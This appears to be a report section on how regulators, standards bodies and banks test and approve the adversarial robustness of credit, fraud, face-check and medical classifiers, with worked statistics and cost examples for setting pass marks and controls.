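In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI, in uses that include credit decisions and fraud detection. Testing and cybersecurity are two of the framework's sixteen components. However, according to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models, and the April principles apply to other models. Most of the classifiers that banks use for credit scoring and fraud detection therefore stay under SR 26-2. The framework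 also creates no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out.

CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that regulators had begun asking banks to map out their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Its unnamed sources said the regulators were gathering information and not yet setting requirements. For now, a US bank's own validators decide whether anyone tests its loan model with attacks before approval.

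A bank's validators have less information when the model comes from a vendor. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but its principles still apply to vendor products, and it describes validating them as important. A black-box attack is one of the few robustness tests that a bank can run without that information.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a law that explicitly mentions adversarial examples. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act sets out ethical principles for AI in general and makes some of them binding for high-risk systems. Article 15 contains the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

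The Act uses "robustness" in a different sense from most research on attacks. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance.

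Testing a loan model with typing errors and missing fields produces evidence for paragraph 4 only. Testing it with CAA, the attack for tabular records, produces evidence for paragraph 5, even if the report calls the result "robust accuracy".

Paragraph 5 also requires the provider's measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. Making the classifier harder to fool is one way to do this. Checking a loan applicant's payslips could count as another, and it would help because no classifier can tell a false income from an identical true one.

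It is less clear whether paragraph 5 covers the most ordinary attacker in lending, a loan applicant who overstates income. The applicant has permission to fill in the form, and lying on it may not amount to "exploiting system vulnerabilities". On that reading, the lie is plain fraud, which other laws cover. A lawyer could argue that paragraph 5 does apply, because the applicant is authorised to submit only true information. A provider would be unwise to leave this attacker out of its threat model just because paragraph 5 might not apply.

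Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical thresholds. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but the article doesn't prescribe a metric for either. One vendor could therefore comply by reporting robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and another by reporting the result of a single-step attack.

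### Which classifiers the Act covers, and from when

Credit scoring is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of a score that denies someone a loan. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, except those used to detect financial fraud. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. It excludes biometric verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

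Article 15 therefore applies to a bank's loan model but generally not to its payment filter or the face check in its app. These exceptions do not match the risk of attack, since card thieves try to get past payment filters every day, while a loan applicant has one file and can try only a few times.

The requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. There are now two dates:

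- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

The postponement is final. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was signed on July 8, 2026, published in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

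Many existing models will remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the requirements start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting Article 15. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that sold one copy before the date can keep selling the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

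Whether a model stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain credit models regularly, but the amending law's explanation refers to changes in design without mentioning retraining. If retraining on new loans doesn't count as a change in design, a model could end up with an entirely new decision boundary and still be exempt. Its old attack results would not show how robust the retrained model is.

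The requirements for medical devices may also change. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission the power to limit particular AI Act requirements for a product if the product's own safety law already provides equivalent protection. Medical devices must still meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, but machinery no longer has to.

### The European standards

EU law often leaves numbers and methods to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. As the European Commission explains, an authority that disagrees must then prove that the system does not meet the requirement. Without such a standard, the provider must find its own way to show that the system's level of robustness is "appropriate".

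The Commission asked for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The first two began as a single document, Part 2 of a draft series called prEN 18229. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, the comment period on that draft closed on January 6, 2026. The committee has since divided the series differently:

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | logging |
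| 2 | transparency |
| 3 | human oversight |
| 4 | accuracy |
| 5 | robustness |

The first three rows come from a list by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal on quality and standards, and the fourth from StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for Part 5, gives a project start date of August 4, 2026, and lists no draft. The parts have been renumbered, but DIN still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary beneath it describes transparency. A validator who buys Part 2 for its robustness requirements may therefore get the wrong document.

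The robustness project started just under 16 months before the rules for credit scoring apply. In that time, the committee has to write a draft, collect comments from its working group and put the text out for public enquiry. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard before the Official Journal can list it. For delayed AI Act standards, an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets the standards bodies skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the committee uses this route for Part 5, a flaw that reviewers find in the robustness tests could remain in the standard until its first revision.

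Even when finished, Part 5 may contain little about attacks, because the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. For a bank that wants to know which attack to run, the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is therefore more important than Part 5. It was not on the Portail Qualité list of published AI standards, although the list did include a 2026 standard on quality management.

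The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers only neural networks. Its first part, which European bodies adopted in December 2023, is a technical report. Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) describes its scope as background on existing methods of assessing robustness, so the report sets no pass/fail criteria for models. The second part, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties.

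The series can help a validator plan a test and describe it in accepted terms. It does not specify a perturbation budget or a minimum certified accuracy for credit models. It also leaves a gap for tree ensembles, which many lenders use and for which proofs are easiest to get because exact methods exist.

### Medical devices in the United States

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a device whose software uses AI. The cybersecurity section briefly mentions model evasion, which it lists with data poisoning and model theft as threats particular to AI.

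The draft recommends that manufacturers address such threats where they apply, but it doesn't specify an attack to run or a score to reach. FDA guidance is not binding, but since 2023 the law has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show the FDA that they have processes to keep the device secure. The FDA's separate guidance on cybersecurity recommends a threat model and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the product.

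A penetration test could include adversarial X-rays, but it could also cover only the network connection and the login screen. For a triage tool such as CXRDetectAI, a manufacturer that keeps outsiders from accessing the images can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to test the classifier itself.

The argument is much weaker if an insurer uses the same software to check claims, because the clinic supplies the image and gains from the result. The FDA assesses a device for its stated medical purpose, so its clearance is no evidence about how the software performs in checking claims.

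### AI Verify

Singapore's government has gone further than most by publishing software that runs an attack on a model. The software, AI Verify, is a free testing toolkit from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the country's media and technology regulator. Companies use it voluntarily to check their own models against a set of principles that includes robustness. It produces a report but sets no pass mark.

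The robustness test runs Boundary Attack, which starts from an input the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original input while keeping it misclassified. The test then reports the model's accuracy on the original and altered inputs.

Accuracy alone is a poor metric for Boundary Attack, because every input the attack returns is misclassified by design, however far it is from the original. Suppose the attack moves five inputs by distances of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 on one model, and ten times as far on another. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on both models, but the mean distances, 2 and 20, show the difference between them.

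If accuracy after the attack is above zero, the attack probably failed on some inputs for reasons other than the model's robustness. It may not have found a misclassified input to start from, or a later conversion may have moved an altered record back across the decision boundary. Neither has much to do with how close the original record was to being classified differently.

This can be very misleading for fraud data. In the earlier example, 200 of 100,000 payments were fraudulent and the model's accuracy was 99.56%. Suppose the attack looks for starting points by generating random records, and the model classifies all of these as legitimate. The attack then has a starting point for every fraud and disguises them all. It has none for legitimate payments, because it would need a random record that the model flags. The report would show accuracy falling only to 99.40%, although the model no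 longer catches any fraud.

If the tester can export the altered inputs, the remedy is to subtract each original from its altered version. This gives the distances, which are enough to plot the whole curve of robust accuracy from a single run.

AI Verify's test requires caution on tabular data because Boundary Attack was made for images and the test has no mask for fields that an applicant cannot change. It can therefore produce impossible loan records, and even the distances are useful only after the tester has removed or repaired those records.

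### Testing face checks

A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer to take a selfie, which software compares with the photo on an identity card. An attacker can hold up a printed photo, play a video or wear a mask, which is known as a presentation attack. It is a kind of evasion attack in which the attacker changes what is in front of the camera instead of editing the pixels.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test for such attacks. A laboratory makes fakes of several types, presents each type many times and counts how often the system accepts it. The standard defines an error rate for each type of fake, the attack presentation classification error rate:

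APCER = fakes of that type classified as genuine / fakes of that type presented

A detector that rejected everyone would have an APCER of 0%, so the laboratory also measures the bona fide presentation classification error rate:

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as fakes / genuine presentations

Both rates describe only the part of the system that looks for fakes. For the system as a whole, which also compares the face with the stored photo, the standard uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate:

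IAPAR = fakes of that type that the whole system accepts as the target person / fakes of that type presented

A mask can get past the detector and still be rejected because it doesn't look enough like the customer. The IAPAR is therefore a better measure of a bank's exposure to fraud, while the APCER is useful for finding which component needs work.

Reporting each type separately matters a great deal. Suppose a laboratory gets these results:

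| Fake | Attempts | Classified as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Photo on a phone screen | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Video of the person blinking | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The 5.5% error rate across all 600 attempts understates the risk, because fraudsters don't divide their attempts evenly between four kinds of fake. Once they learn that the video works, they will use it every time, and one attempt in five will succeed. If the fakes take similar effort to make, the relevant error rate is the one for the type that succeeds most often.

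ISO/IEC 30107-3 itself contains no pass mark. Certification schemes and technical rules add one:

- NIST's digital identity guidelines, which it revised in 2025, recommend an IAPAR below 7% for biometric systems that people use to log in.
- Google's 2022 rules for phones with Android 13 allow the strongest class of face or fingerprint sensor to accept no more than 7% of simpler fakes and no more than 20% of harder ones.

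If the video counts as a harder fake and the 20% applies to the whole system, the product in the table would narrowly pass Google's limits but fail NIST's. Both 7% figures apply to unlocking a phone or logging in, where the system already knows the customer. The same limit may not be strict enough for a bank opening accounts, where a successful fraudster gets a new account in someone else's name.

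Even if none of 150 attempts with one type of fake succeeds, the test shows only that the true success rate is probably below 2%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the laboratory used the same mask for all 150 attempts, it learned less about masks in general than about that mask.

### Why face checks can have a pass mark

Pass marks are possible here mainly because the attacks are physical objects that a laboratory can list, make and use in the same way on every product. A score against printed photos therefore means roughly the same thing for two vendors. Robust accuracy depends on how well a program searches for inputs that fool the classifier, so a pass mark for it would favour vendors that ran weaker attacks.

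The laboratory also always knows the right answer, because a mask is a fake however good it is. It therefore doesn't need a perturbation budget to keep the right answer from changing. In lending, the right answer can change, since an applicant who asks for a smaller loan may deserve a better grade.

Effort is also easier to grade. Testers sort fakes by the time, skill and equipment needed to make them, so Google can set a stricter limit for printed photos than for more elaborate fakes. Kireev and colleagues grade attacks on loan and payment records by their cost in dollars, but each tester has to draw up a price list.

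A vendor's certificate under ISO/IEC 30107-3, even if accurate, covers only the kinds of fake that the laboratory tested, so attackers who use a new material fall outside it. It also doesn't cover injection attacks, in which the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds a generated video straight into the app, though these may be what a bank with online customers worries about most. Injection attacks need a separate test, and European standards bodies published a technical specification for one, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

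## How a robustness figure should count in approval

None of the rules for loans, payments or scans sets a minimum robustness score, so whoever approves a model has to decide how much the score matters. The approver can set a fixed pass mark, compare the score with that of the model already in use or a simple baseline, or treat it as one piece of evidence in a wider argument that the system is safe.

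### The case for a fixed pass mark

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that every AI system should meet minimum requirements before approval. Doms worked for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA. The paper proposes deriving the minimum from a risk analysis of the particular use, then testing the model on random samples drawn after training. Nessler and colleagues argue that a test result leads to no clear conclusion without a minimum. They rank protection against attacks second to ordinary performance, so setting a minimum for robustness extends their argument.

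*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns such a pass mark into a statistical test. The tester chooses an attack, a norm, a budget and the highest acceptable success rate for the attack. A model passes only if its results would be unlikely if the true rate were above that limit. The experiments used a limit of 10%, a 5% allowed chance of wrongly passing a model, and 1,000 test images. Under the paper's formula, a model then passes if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 images.

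A search program looks for the attack's most damaging settings, such as the number of steps, so a developer can't pass by choosing weak ones. In AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), Feng describes the result as a "clear pass-or-fail score". But good models can fail, and one with a true rate of 8% would do so nearly half the time.

### The case for a comparison

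European transport regulation has a rule called GAMAB, French for "overall at least as good". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A bank could apply the same rule to a new loan model. April 2026 guidance from the FDIC and two other US agencies already mentions benchmarking against other models as a practical way to assess some models.

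The best argument for a comparison is that rejecting a new model usually means keeping the old one, which may be easier to fool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI systems often replace people or software that nobody ever formally certified. In that case, "no worse than before" may be the only standard available. Comparisons also require less accuracy from the test. In the Nairobi phone experiment, the simulation correctly predicted which scoring rule would be harmed more by gaming, but greatly overestimated the damage to the standard rule.

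### The case for a wider argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a six-stage process for building one for a machine-learning component. A lender might claim in its safety case that false income statements will cost it less than $100,000 a year. The evidence could include an attack test, a random audit of stated incomes and records of payslip checks.

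This approach makes sense because the same score can be harmless in one system and alarming in another. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), which covers automated driving, describes "safe enough" as an argument, not just a number. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines evidence of a classifier's robustness with its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use.

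The drawback of a safety case is the work it takes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) builds one for a pedestrian emergency brake and reports that the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of evidence. A bank with hundreds of models could do this only for the most important ones.

### Gaming, weak attacks and different uses

A fixed pass mark is the easiest standard to game. PROSAC counts an attack as successful only if the model was right before the attack and wrong after it. A model that gets 5% of inputs right therefore has an attack success rate of at most 5%, so it passes the 10% limit under any attack. A robustness pass mark needs to be paired with a minimum for ordinary accuracy.

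Nessler and colleagues insist on new samples because nobody could rule out information about a fixed test set leaking into training. New samples do not stop a developer from training against a known attack, as with the LendingClub models that scored higher under attack than on clean loans. Validators should therefore keep some of their attacks secret. Piorkowski and colleagues mention using several metrics as a defence against gaming, but add that the results can conflict and are hard to interpret without expertise.

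Standards can slip when each new model is compared only with the one it replaces. Suppose a bank accepts any new model whose robust accuracy is at most 2 percentage points below the old one's. After five replacements, robust accuracy could have fallen from 60% to 50% without any model failing the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" effect in frontier AI. Comparing every new model with the same old model would prevent it.

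A developer writing a safety case may include only favourable evidence or explain away a bad score. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that regulators also read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. In a bank, the validators could write the risk case.

Weak attacks make all three approaches less reliable. *AI Security Literacy* (2026) compares single-step and ten-step attacks on the same classifiers and concludes that a robustness number depends on the evaluation at least as much as on the training. With a fixed pass mark, a weaker attack lets more models pass. Comparisons are less affected if the attack is equally weak on both models, but often it isn't. For example, a tester can calculate a linear scorecard's robust accuracy under an L∞ budget exactly, but an attack on a neural network gives only an upper bound, so the comparison favors the network.

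A safety case can add other evidence, including proofs. Exact verification methods exist for boosted trees, so *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) is too pessimistic about these models when it argues that tests can reveal defects in an AI system but that neither tests nor verification can prove their absence. Proofs can also mislead people. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, warns of a gap between what users expect from a "guaranteed" claim and what the certificate delivers. PROSAC's title describes its certification as "provably safe", although the guarantee covers one attack at one budget.

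The strongest reason against a universal pass mark is that classifiers have different uses. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of similar networks that look for disease in images. In the first, researchers ran six attacks, each at three strengths, on a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the second, researchers trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from China and tested it on American ones, without any attacks. A hospital would learn little from a minimum score under attack about whether the tuberculosis model works on its own patients.

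The wider argument is the strongest of the three, largely because it can include the other two. The lender can derive a pass mark from its own costs and threat model, and also require that a new model be no easier to fool than a fixed reference. For a minor model, a one-page argument may be enough.

Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised a draft rule that required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". They favoured requiring reasonable risk reduction, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. That input matters in lending because wrong rejections harm honest applicants, whereas the bank loses money on wrong approvals.

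### An approval procedure

The order of the steps matters because a team that has already seen the results can find reasons to accept almost any score.

1. State the robustness claim and the threat model. Owotogbe and colleagues want the scope to list any exclusions and justify them. A lender might exclude forged payslips because another team tests for those.
2. Choose the attacks. For a neural network on loan data, these could be CAA, an attack that uses only outputs, and one designed around any unusual defence. For boosted trees, an exact method may be feasible. The validators should first run each attack on a model they know to be fragile, because an attack that fails there is probably faulty.
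3. Set the acceptance criteria before testing. They should cover the metric, the budget, the sample size, the minimum ordinary accuracy and the treatment of timeouts. They should also say whether the measured rate or the upper end of its confidence interval has to meet the limit.
4. Have independent validators run the tests. Developers can supply working code and explain their defences, but the validators choose the records. If a vendor restricts access, the report has to say how that limits the conclusion.
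5. Report the full curve and the failures. Failures include both successful attacks and attacks that crashed or ran out of time. Loan officers should see some of the altered files, since they can tell whether a real applicant could submit them.
6. Decide, with conditions if necessary. The bank could approve the model only for loans below a certain amount, or only with payslip checks. The April 2026 guidance suggests limits on use and closer monitoring when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete. The same measures suit a model with a known weakness.
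7. Fix what triggers a re-test. Triggers could include retraining, a new data field, a different decision threshold, a vendor update, a stronger published attack, or more false statements in random audits. A fixed date catches changes that nobody noticed.

A bank should also decide in advance what happens when a model narrowly fails. If the developers may retrain the model and try again, the validators need to test it on new records and with at least one new attack. Otherwise the developers can keep adjusting the model until it passes by luck.

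### What no successes in 300 trials can show

Suppose the validators attack 300 randomly chosen loan files and never succeed. If the attack's true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. The validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. With a true rate of 0.9%, they would still see no successes about 7% of the time. A quick approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a success. A single success in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

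PROSAC gives the same answer here. When no attack succeeds, its p-value formula reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the highest acceptable rate and n is the number of trials.

The trials must be independent. If the validators take 30 loan files and attack each in ten slightly different ways, the results within each file will be similar. In the worst case, they have only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 9.5%.

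The 1% limit applies only to the attack that the validators ran, on files like those in the test. Another attack could succeed on half of the same 300 files. Repeated attempts also raise the risk: a card thief with a 1% chance of success each time has a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Turning success rates into money

An attack's success rate says nothing about how often people attack or what each success costs. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, combine all three. They divide a model's use into scenarios, estimate the average damage in each, and weight it by how likely the scenario is:

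risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …

Each ρ, called a key risk indicator, is the average damage in one scenario. The weights α add up to 1. Judging a model by robust accuracy alone means giving the attack scenario a weight of 1, as if every applicant were an attacker.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 3% of whom manipulate their applications. Attacks succeed on 20% of these applications with model A and on 5% with model B, which developers have hardened. Each wrong approval costs $4,000. Model B also makes 40 extra errors on ordinary applications, each costing $1,500.

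| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who manipulate | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong approvals | 60 | 15 |
| Cost of wrong approvals | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of extra ordinary errors | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $120,000 |

Model B saves $180,000 on manipulated applications, but its extra errors cost $60,000, so its net saving is $120,000. By the formula, the risk per applicant is $24 for A and $12 for B.

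If the share of applicants who manipulate is s, model B saves 10,000 × s × 0.15 × $4,000, or $6,000,000 × s. This equals the $60,000 cost of the extra errors when s is 1%, so model B is worth choosing only if the share is higher than that. A random audit of stated incomes can help the lender find out whether it is.

The success rates are also uncertain, because real applicants may succeed much less often than an attack program. If the true rates are a fifth of the measured ones, at 4% and 1%, model B saves only $36,000 on manipulated applications and is no longer worth its extra errors. The break-even share rises to 5%.

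Schwerdtner and colleagues tried their method on 20 image classifiers, with scenarios for sensor faults, random noise, weather and attacks. They ranked the classifiers by a plain average of the indicators. A bank should not rank classifiers this way, because good results for noise can offset a bad result under attack. In the same study, one change to the training loss made networks much more resistant to attacks but hardly changed their resistance to other disturbances. The attacks all used gradients, so gradient masking could explain this gain.

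### When the number of attackers responds

The calculation holds the share of manipulators fixed at 3%, but people manipulate more when manipulation works. If that share is proportional to the success rate and is 3% with model A, it falls to 0.75% with model B. Model B's wrong approvals then cost $15,000, and its total advantage over model A rises from $120,000 to $165,000.

This can mislead a lender that already uses model B. Suppose an audit finds that 0.75% of applicants manipulate, which is below the break-even share of 1%. At that share, switching to model A would save $15,000, because A avoids $60,000 in ordinary errors and adds only $45,000 in wrong approvals. But once applicants discover that A is easier to fool, the share rises back to 3%, and the switch costs $165,000.

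How quickly this happens depends on what applicants can learn. Borrowers who apply once every few years may never notice that the model has changed, while paid brokers who submit hundreds of applications could notice within weeks. A lender can run the calculation with the share observed today and again with a much higher one. If the two calculations lead to different choices of model, the lender could try the new model on a small random group of applicants and watch for changes in what they report. The trial would understate the response if news of the weakness spreads only after a full launch.

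### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

In the example, model B's 40 extra errors lower its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, each further percentage point of accuracy it loses raises the break-even share of manipulators by 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness can therefore determine which model is the better choice.

Robust CIFAR-10 image models on RobustBench averaged 7.6 points lower accuracy on clean images than comparable undefended ones, which is a substantial loss. A loan model with that loss would be worth choosing only if at least 19% of applicants manipulated their inputs. Feng and colleagues found that their three adversarially trained ImageNet models were harder to attack but classified clean images noticeably less well. Within each family of ordinarily trained networks, the larger ones were more robust,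 so a larger model may be an alternative to adversarial training. Ordinary design choices can involve the same trade-off. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

On loan data, adversarial training seems to reduce performance much less. It lowered the ROC AUC of the LendingClub transformer by less than 0.005, and Baviskar reports a slight improvement on clean data, from 0.735 to 0.743. These results come from weak or narrow attacks, and training against stronger ones might reduce performance more. ROC AUC also doesn't show how many decisions change at the lender's own threshold. The lender should count the extra wrong rejections and wrong approvals separately, since they have different consequences and affect different people.

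### Differences between demographic groups

An average can hide a large gap between groups. If robust accuracy is 85% for three quarters of applicants and 65% for the rest, the overall figure is 80%. Such a gap can arise even if the model applies the same formula to everyone, because one group's files may lie closer to the decision boundary, where smaller changes flip the decision.

There is little evidence on how large such gaps are in lending. Baviskar writes that attacks widened the differences in predicted risk and error rates between sensitive groups, but gives no figures. A lender would have to measure the gap on its own data, with enough records from each group. If a group makes up 100 of 1,000 test records and its robust accuracy is 80%, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy is about 72% to 88%.

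A gap in attack success mainly means that more dishonest members of the group get through. Honest members are harmed by the lender's response rather than by the gap itself. Suppose model B's 40 extra errors are all wrong rejections, 30 in a group of 2,000 applicants and 10 among the remaining 8,000. The extra rejection rate is then 1.5% in the first group, twelve times the 0.125% in the second.

In EU law, a neutral rule that puts people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but model B is harder to justify as necessary if payslip checks would prevent as much fraud with fewer wrong rejections.

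In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants worse because of race, sex or other protected traits. Courts and regulators have also applied it to neutral rules with unequal effects, known as disparate impact, but federal agencies have retreated from this since 2025. State law may still cover disparate impact. Using a different threshold for each group to close a gap between them could itself be unlawful unequal treatment. Lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so they would have to estimate it to measure the gap.

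The approval file should show ordinary errors and robust accuracy for each group wherever the law allows the lender to measure them. It should also record which less harmful alternatives the lender considered.

### Controls outside the model

Payslips can expose false incomes that no classifier could detect, but checking every applicant is expensive. A robustness test can show which applicants to check. The lender reruns each approved application with the stated income cut by 10% and asks for a payslip if the decision changes to a rejection. As long as nobody overstates income by more than 10% and a higher income never hurts an applicant, this catches every approval that depends on an overstated income.

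Suppose all the manipulation in the example is of this kind. The lender checks 2,000 approvals at $20 each and catches 80% of the lies.

| Choice | Wrong approvals | Extra ordinary errors | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $240,000 | $0 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Model B | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Model A with checks | $48,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $88,000 |
| Model B with checks | $12,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $112,000 |

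Model A, the less robust model, is now the cheapest choice when used with checks. With checks, model B prevents only nine more wrong approvals than A, which saves $36,000, but its extra errors still cost $60,000. A pass mark based on the model's robustness alone would have favoured B.

The checks have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Some honest borrowers will go to another lender instead of sending documents. Self-employed applicants may have no payslips, so the lender needs another form of proof for them. The lender should also test whether the checks burden one group more than others. The 80% is an assumption, which the lender can test by adding realistic forgeries to the process and counting how many the staff catch.

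Other decisions need different controls. A card payment has to go through within seconds, so a bank might ask for a one-time code or limit the number of attempts. An insurer that uses a classifier on scans could get them directly from the hospital's archive so that the claimant can't alter them.

If the lender approves model A because of the payslip checks, the checks should be a written condition of the approval. Dropping them to speed up lending would add $192,000 in wrong approvals for every 10,000 applicants, even though the model and its robustness score would stay the same.
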